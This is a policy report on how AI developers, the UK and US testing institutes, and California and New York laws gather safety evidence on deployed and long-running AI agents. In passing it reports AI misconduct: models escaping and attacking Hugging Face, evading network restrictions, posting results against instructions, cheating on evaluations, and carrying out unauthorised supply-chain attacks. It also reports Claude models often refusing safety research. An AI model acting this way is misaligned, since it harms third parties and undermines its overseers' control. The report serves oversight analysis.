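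OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and trained this model to do better. It added a monitor that reviewed whole sequences of actions and could pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

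The replay is a fairly easy test because the same kinds of failures had shaped the safeguards, so it gives less reason to expect the safeguards to catch a new kind. But the episode as a whole is strong evidence that short tests are not enough for a model like this, and it comes from a company with good reason to want its tests to be sufficient. It also suggests that a small, closely watched deployment before a large one would be a practical approach for other developers.

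### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

When Hugging Face was attacked, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a company monitors only the models it considers dangerous, it will collect the least evidence about the ones it wrongly considers safe.

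OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for all models above a certain capability. Since 7 August, monitoring has also covered all of Astra's work with tools. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing required. The requirement still depends on an estimate of capability, so a similar mistake is possible with a model that OpenAI places below the cut-off.

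On 18 August, OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to both the attack and the results for Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats this as a goal and was still writing a framework for it.

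In a further incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions, and the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI disclosed the incident in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Most of these changes call for evidence earlier, during training and internal use, which is reasonable because the incidents happened there. As a result, the biggest shock to a company framework so far has done little to increase what OpenAI must show about a model that customers have been using for a year.

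### Whether evidence from use can reverse a release

All three companies could withdraw a model over something they learned after release, but none of their frameworks specifies a finding from public use that would require them to.

OpenAI comes closest to describing a procedure. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions about deployment, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's examples of useful evidence include user reports and inspections of past deployments that show no significant unexpected failures. It calls these examples illustrative, so a release need not rely on any of them.

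Google's assessments and safeguards "may be updated" as a result of post-market monitoring. An internal governance body must review any material change to a safety case. For models that have reached a threshold, Google can also consider how often related incidents have happened, which could lead it to require stronger safeguards after repeated incidents or accept weaker ones after few or none. A record of few or no incidents is useful only if someone was looking for them, and under the framework Google decides how much to monitor.

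Anthropic must reassess in every Risk Report whether the benefits of its public models justify the risks, which gives it a regular occasion to reverse a release. But the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and the other is when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe.

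Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework were stricter and committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development. GovAI's researchers think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it would not follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

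For now, the firmer obligation is the EU Code's rule on restricting or withdrawing models whose risk becomes unacceptable, since all three companies have signed the Code. OpenAI's document on its legal duties follows the Code more closely than the company's *Preparedness Framework* does. It includes the Code's requirement to list the conditions under which the reasons for accepting a risk might fail. It also includes the six-monthly reviews, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

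### Other developers' models

All three frameworks mention other developers, but as competitors. Google can take into account that another company's model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model then adds less risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. If Anthropic justifies a high level of risk partly by pointing to its competitors, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs.

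These comparisons treat the risks from different models as separate amounts to rank or add up. They leave out the risk that arises when the models interact.

Models from different developers already interact by accident. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its contest results on GitHub against instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. According to OpenAI, Claude used the idea in its own entry and credited the post. The exchange caused no harm, but neither developer had planned it.

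The frameworks allow for some tests of interaction. OpenAI could test for collusion with oversight models, and Anthropic's argument about sabotage would be weak if it left out possible cooperation among several agents. In both cases, though, the company could limit itself to its own models. That may be enough for AI systems working inside one company, which are Anthropic's main near-term concern at this threshold.

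Companies can also do more than their frameworks require. OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include one test of this kind for GPT-6.2. OpenAI says the test checks whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. This is directly relevant to interaction between different developers' systems, since a customer's agent may well receive requests from a stranger's. OpenAI's description does not specify which models the other agents run on, but this probably matters less for a simple request than for a long negotiation.

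OpenAI is still working to extend its tests to longer interactions. Its framework does not require it to test either longer interactions or interactions with other agents. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. A system card that left out both longer interactions and other agents could still meet that commitment.

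Outside assessors may soon examine some of the evidence from internal use. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other things, the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

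The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four evaluators a good choice but objects that the arrangement falls short of the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Altman made that pledge after Anthropic made a similar one. Even with full access, Apollo would be checking how the models behave inside OpenAI and would not assess a customer's agent that had been running for months.

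## What government testing programmes examine

The British and American governments test some leading AI models before the public can use them. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither programme has the power to block the release of a model that does badly. Most published results cover what a single model can do, particularly in hacking, though British testers also study how models tend to behave. Neither programme requires developers to supply records from months of use or to test their models alongside a competitor's.

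### How the testers get access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological misuse, how well they act on their own, and how well their safeguards work. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. The UK government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and the institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that lets them share data. Microsoft joined as a partner in May 2026.

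A company can still decline to share a particular model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to evaluate models.

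Voluntary access has some advantages. AISI has examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, to see what gets past them. A company might be more reluctant to give this kind of access to an agency that could block a model's release.

The American counterpart is a centre within NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when the Trump administration began using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and the centre became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states that the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre also represents the US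 abroad against "burdensome" regulation of American technology, a role unsuited to a regulator.

The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This priority tends to leave out interaction between different companies' agents, for the same reason that OpenAI's rule of tracking only measurable dangers does.

### A joint test of hacking skills

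In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at hacking. The assessment covers only the risk of cyberattacks.

One test, ExploitBench, gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measured how far they got in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

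The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network, but gives a poor estimate of how often it would succeed. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. Because a single run in which a model behaves well is almost no evidence that it is safe, a test designed to find the most a model can do is a poor substitute for evidence about how it behaves in long use.

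The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. The testers switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, which the public cannot do. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Adding a defending agent from another developer would have tested how different developers' systems interact.

Each attempt could be long, though, using up to 100 million tokens, about five times as many as a run of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The testers measured how far the attack got, but not whether the model was still following its instructions late in the run. Researchers could check this in the records of runs that the institutes already carry out.

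Other AISI work suggests this would be worthwhile. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a test of ability can also reveal what they tend to do. It also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, which is a reason to distrust results from tests that stop early.

The institutes published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model, so the launch could not have depended on those results. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July.

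### A British test of sabotage

AISI has also tested whether models would secretly undermine research into AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. According to a summary by the website Nexairi, the researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. However, the two Claude models often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or involvement in their own training.

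Because the models could not reliably distinguish the test from real use, the result is more informative than a clean score on a conventional test, but it is evidence only about the situations the researchers tried. The refusals also matter, because a model that often declines safety work could slow that work without sabotaging anything.

In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This finding is relevant to whether and how OpenAI should offer the model, but under a voluntary arrangement OpenAI decides what to do about it.

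Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI tightened the security of its evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. Putting several developers' agents on the open internet for weeks would give more realistic evidence about how they interact, but would also give them more opportunities to do harm.

### The August framework for testing hacking capabilities

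President Trump ordered a new American testing programme on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

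Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Thirty days would be enough for two consecutive simulations as long as *Emergence World*. But the order calls for the government to measure hacking skills and does not mention long-term behaviour or interaction. The testing period also ends before the trusted partners start using the model, so the government would need a separate arrangement to learn from their experience.

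A high score does not lead to a ban, because the order rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or require approval before release. The government can still pressure companies informally. Its request about AISI had no apparent legal force, but Anthropic appears to have followed it, so a company might also agree to delay a release if officials asked.

The White House finished the framework by early August. Its tests are meant to gauge models' offensive capabilities before wider release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials did not disclose the document, the measures they would use or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing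 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, because publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. These reasons apply much less to basic facts, such as how long the tests last and whether they involve more than one agent. The framework could include tests of week-long attacks by teams of agents without outsiders knowing. Even then, the tests would not be a requirement, because no developer has to take part.

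### The American centre's capacity

The centre has few resources for longer or more complicated tests. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). Staff have left, and the centre has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

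Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has called for more government support for it.

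The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released its reports on AI systems. The centre still publishes guidance. NIST lists the October practices on incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Anyone trying to judge a particular model needs the evaluations more than the guidance. The centre's most recent evaluation appears to be the Kimi K3 assessment, which the institutes last updated on 12 August.

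### The October practices and deployed systems

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA says the practices focus mostly on agents before deployment and other high-risk systems that are not public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

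The practices partly cover deployed systems, and the document says they "may also apply to deployers". Organisations should assess the risks before deployment and proceed only if senior leaders are satisfied. After an incident, they should preserve what they need from the deployment environment to investigate it. The agencies also ask for voluntary reports of incidents and near misses. None of this requires a company to measure how its agents behave when nothing appears to have gone wrong.

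The document defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's rules, controls or security measures, so the definition covers groups of agents. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, which gives odd results when agents from different companies interact.

If a supplier's hacked agent tricked a bank's agent into sending it customer records, the transfer would not count as a control incident because an adversary directed it, though it would probably be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The same transfer could count if the supplier's agent asked for the records by mistake and the bank's agent broke the bank's rules by sending them. The bidding between the two purchasing agents that doubled a chip's price would not count, since neither agent broke its operator's rules.

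*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that NIST's document is written for AI developers, although many of the organisations harmed in recent incidents were not running the agents involved. It argues that a developer can see what its agent said and which tools it called, but only the business that receives those calls can see what they did. It also warns that businesses typically keep logs for 90 days, while developers have sometimes taken about that long or longer to tell those affected. Mitiga has a commercial interest in businesses taking this problem seriously, but the point about records is sound and applies equally to evidence about how different developers' systems interact.

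NIST's plans could fill some of these gaps. It intends to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and to examine how monitoring and record-keeping need to change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in a NIST workshop had stressed that people responding to an incident need to see what deployed systems are doing and know which company is responsible for what. The guidance would help companies that want to keep better records, but it would not require companies to do so.

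### Research on agents and on deployment

In July 2025, an international network of government institutes held a joint exercise on testing agents. The subjects AISI names include leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, but not how different developers' agents affect each other. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation. Shared methods could eventually make it easier to test several developers' models together.

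AISI's own research has concentrated on other subjects. None of the titles on its blog up to October 2026 mentions interaction among groups of agents, although the Australian government has published a report on that subject. The closest work is on AI monitors that watch coding agents for sabotage. These systems interact, but a developer or tester controls both sides. Titles are only a rough guide, and some of the 60 alignment projects for which AISI announced funding in February 2026 may study larger groups.

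NIST has an initiative that aims to ensure AI agents can work securely for their users and operate with one another. Common standards could help investigators identify agents and compare their records. They will also make it easier for agents from different companies to connect, so there will be more interactions to test.

Both governments have also studied AI in use. AISI analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what tasks agents perform. The results could help testers choose realistic tasks, but they do not measure how safely a particular model behaves after weeks of work. In March, NIST (2026) published a report on monitoring AI after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review. It describes repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. The American centre thus knows about the gap, but it wrote the report to guide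 future research and does not ask developers for evidence in it.

Government purchasing is a more promising way to create a requirement. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. An agency could refuse to buy a model that did badly, or ask for six months of monitoring records before renewing a contract. The published description of the agreement covers evaluation at the time of purchase but does not yet include monitoring records.

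### The White House Accord

The US government has come closest to asking for evidence from deployment in a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord, which calls for controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". Under the Accord, an internal team and an outside auditor should check that the controls work, and an independent committee of each company's board should oversee them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump nevertheless called it morally binding.

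At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines of the end of 2026 for setting up the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These audits could produce evidence from deployment if the auditors examined how agents behave after weeks of work for customers. The auditors might only confirm that a monitoring system exists and that someone responds to its alerts. The dates announced in December do not determine which of these the auditors will do. Each company hires its own auditor. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

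## What California and New York require of frontier developers

California and New York require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it. Neither state directly requires tests of prolonged use or of interaction between different companies' systems, so a developer has to produce such evidence mainly when its own framework promises it. Both laws also impose two duties that depend less on the framework. Developers must report the most serious incidents, and large ones must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

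### Dates, amendments and federal opposition

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law and removed the act's strongest provision. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that the original version prohibited a developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The amended act has no similar condition on release.

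The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then circulated a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. It would also make large developers hire independent auditors every six months. The auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety plan, so they would not necessarily examine long deployment or interactions between systems either.

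Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the bill as the strongest federal proposal so far. Congress does not appear to have overridden either state law by early December.

### Who has to do what

Both laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027.

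New York's act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

The table compares the main duties in *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, with those in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

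| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment |
| Report on a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of confirming it or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
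| Maximum fine (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The transparency report that the laws require at deployment must include basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer can publish all this on the day it releases the model, and no official has to approve it. The developer must publish a second report on the model only if it substantially modifies the model.

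New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The act lists names, addresses, owners and contact details as the statement's contents, but not safety evidence.

The main fines apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also publish basic reports and report incidents. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

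### A legal duty to keep one's own promises

Under both laws, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors, incidents and internal use. New York, unlike California, requires the description to be "in detail". Neither list includes how a model behaves over long use, how the developer monitors its customers' use, or how the model interacts with other companies' systems.

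Suppose one company promises in its framework to test its public models on week-long tasks every six months, and another promises only to run tests before release. If neither runs the week-long tests, the state can fine only the first. The first company can also drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic's promise to report on all its public models every three to six months would be enforceable in this way if the company included it in the framework it publishes under these laws. A company can also write a separate document for legal purposes, and Mondaq describes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as expressly designed to align with the state laws. That document includes the six-monthly reviews from the EU Code, so California might be able to enforce that commitment unless OpenAI limited it to Europe. None of the main frameworks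 of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promises tests with another developer's systems, so the states have little to enforce on that subject.

The ban on false statements reaches slightly further, because it covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk regardless of what a developer's framework covers. If a company announced that its agents could not carry out a major cyberattack alone, while its own records showed them doing so after three days of work, it could be breaking the law. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that had never examined long runs would be in a safer legal position than one that had examined them and withheld what it found.

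In the earlier example, a company tests a model on two-hour tasks and releases it in March. The company would need to produce one transparency report for the model. Over the next year it would have to review its framework once and would normally send four summaries about internal use. It would not have to mention in any of these documents that customers had started leaving the model to work for a week.

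### Harm from several developers' systems

The two laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does one of three things:

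- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

A sudden disaster involving models from two developers could fit this definition. Suppose the two companies' agents attack a power grid together, without human supervision, and cause $1.2 billion in damage. Both developers would probably have to report it, because the threshold applies to the incident's total damage rather than each developer's share, and a model can contribute materially without being the only cause.

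The definition does not cover slower, more ordinary harm. If agents from different developers outbid each other in 10,000 markets and cost buyers $150,000 in each, buyers would lose $1.5 billion. But the loss would come from thousands of separate auctions rather than a single incident, and overbidding is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Even secret price-fixing between agents would be hard to include, because the listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft.

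The definition also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not contribute materially. If one company's agent finds and shares a software flaw that another company's agent uses in an attack, the first developer could argue that its model did no more than an ordinary security tool would. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. That provision doesn't cancel the duty to report, but when two developers' models cause harm together, each developer can blame the other.

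### Which incidents developers must report

A "critical safety incident" is any of four things. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The fourth category excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it.

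Loss of control is the broadest category for harm from interacting systems, since a single injury is enough to qualify. But neither law defines "loss of control." In the earlier example, two agents bidding for a scarce chip delay the repair of a ventilator. Both agents act within their instructions, so their developers could deny having lost control of anything.

The fourth category covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer. It excludes cases where an agent lies to another company's agent or helps that agent hide something from a customer.

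California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this reporting gap a mistake.

New York's original definition might have covered the breach. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this suggested that the model *could* cause critical harm. The March amendment replaced that definition with California's.

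Small failures that recur over months are even less likely to qualify. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model in testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The applications hurt no one, and neither state's law provides for reviewing minor incidents together to see whether they form a pattern.

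A report on a qualifying incident only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use was involved. The developer does not have to name other companies' systems, preserve their records, or report how many sessions ran without trouble. Members of the public can also file reports, which could help when a business has seen what another company's agent did. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

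Both states can let developers meet their duty to report incidents through a federal rule or guidance document that is at least as strict. In October, the White House began designing a federal process for incident reports, according to Hoefer. If New York accepted it as a substitute, developers would still have to send the state copies of their reports, which California's SB 53 does not require.

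### Summaries of internal use

The summaries of internal use are the only safety evidence that either law requires regularly once a model is in use. They could reveal much about long-running agents, because developers use such agents for their own research. A developer's framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight, and a developer that runs teams of agents for weeks could hardly assess this risk well from short tests of one agent.

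A developer has to submit only a summary of "any assessment", and the laws do not specify how long an assessment must run or how often the developer must do a new one. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers can't check them. A developer that sends California four summaries a year about its own staff's use of a model does not have to send the state any scheduled information about what the same model does for millions of customers.

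### The argument over this design

The main defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some power to check their claims, an approach that is meant to produce evidence for later rules. The design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used in drafting the law.

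This argument is fairly strong for long deployment and interacting systems. If California had prescribed a test for either in 2025, it would probably have chosen a poor one, and developers might still be running it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* likewise argues that disclosure leaves more room to experiment than rigid technical rules. Frameworks must describe how a developer incorporates national and international standards. A future standard for testing agents together could therefore influence frameworks without a new statute, though developers would not have to adopt it.

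The design also adds little work for developers, who can put their transparency reports in the system cards they already publish. Because the frameworks are public, anyone can compare them and notice what they all leave out.

Because companies mostly choose which evidence they produce, a law meant to fill gaps in knowledge will do little about subjects that no company has promised to study. Fines for broken promises may also discourage companies from making specific promises, such as a minimum length for tests.

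Both states also have weak ways to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. Late amendments, which Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, limited SB 53's special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed agents failing late in customers' tasks might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's final act has neither whistleblower protections nor the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois, which passed a similar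 law in July 2026, does require yearly independent audits.

California may soon change its approach. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to recommend ways to verify frameworks independently and to make more loss-of-control incidents reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

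Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which were published on 18 November. The state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing during deployment could supply some of the missing evidence about long-term use, but the summary does not mention interaction between companies' systems. Newsom has also signed two bills that prepare for outside checks, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors.

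New York could collect some of this evidence without a new statute. The office that will run the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). For example, the office could require incident reports to state how long an agent had been running and which other developers' systems were involved. It is less clear whether the office could also order developers to run new tests, because the section refers to reporting and publishing information.

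## Whether missing requirements steer safety research

Missing requirements are probably one reason researchers know little about long deployment and about how different companies' agents interact, but most of the evidence is only correlational. The clearest link between rules and research is a set of EU contracts for work on the risks that the Code of Practice names. Research on interacting agents has grown without a requirement for it, funded by philanthropies, a British government agency and Google.

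### The argument, step by step

A developer that must test a model for biological-weapons risks before releasing it will build the test or pay someone else to. Evaluators specialise in such tests because they need customers, and academic researchers work on methods that developers and governments might adopt. No release depends on six months of deployment records or on a trial with a competitor's agent, so there is less money for producing either.

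The argument also implies that the gap would last, because a test that nobody funds stays crude, and regulators then have a good reason not to require it. OpenAI's rule of tracking only measurable dangers works in much the same way.

Each step could fail. Developers might pay for evidence that no rule requires because it helps them sell a reliable product. Researchers might choose topics out of curiosity or to suit their funders. Rules and research might also have a common cause. If legislators, companies and scientists all worry about engineered pandemics, legislators will write rules about them while companies and scientists study them, and the research might continue even if legislators repealed the rules.

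### Where the money goes

The EU contracts come from a €9.08 million tender. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* explains that the AI Office wanted outside help monitoring compliance with the AI Act and divided the work into six lots, five of them for particular risks. According to the LessWrong forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, cyberattacks got €2 million, weapons and loss of control €1.8 million each, and manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks €1.2 million each.

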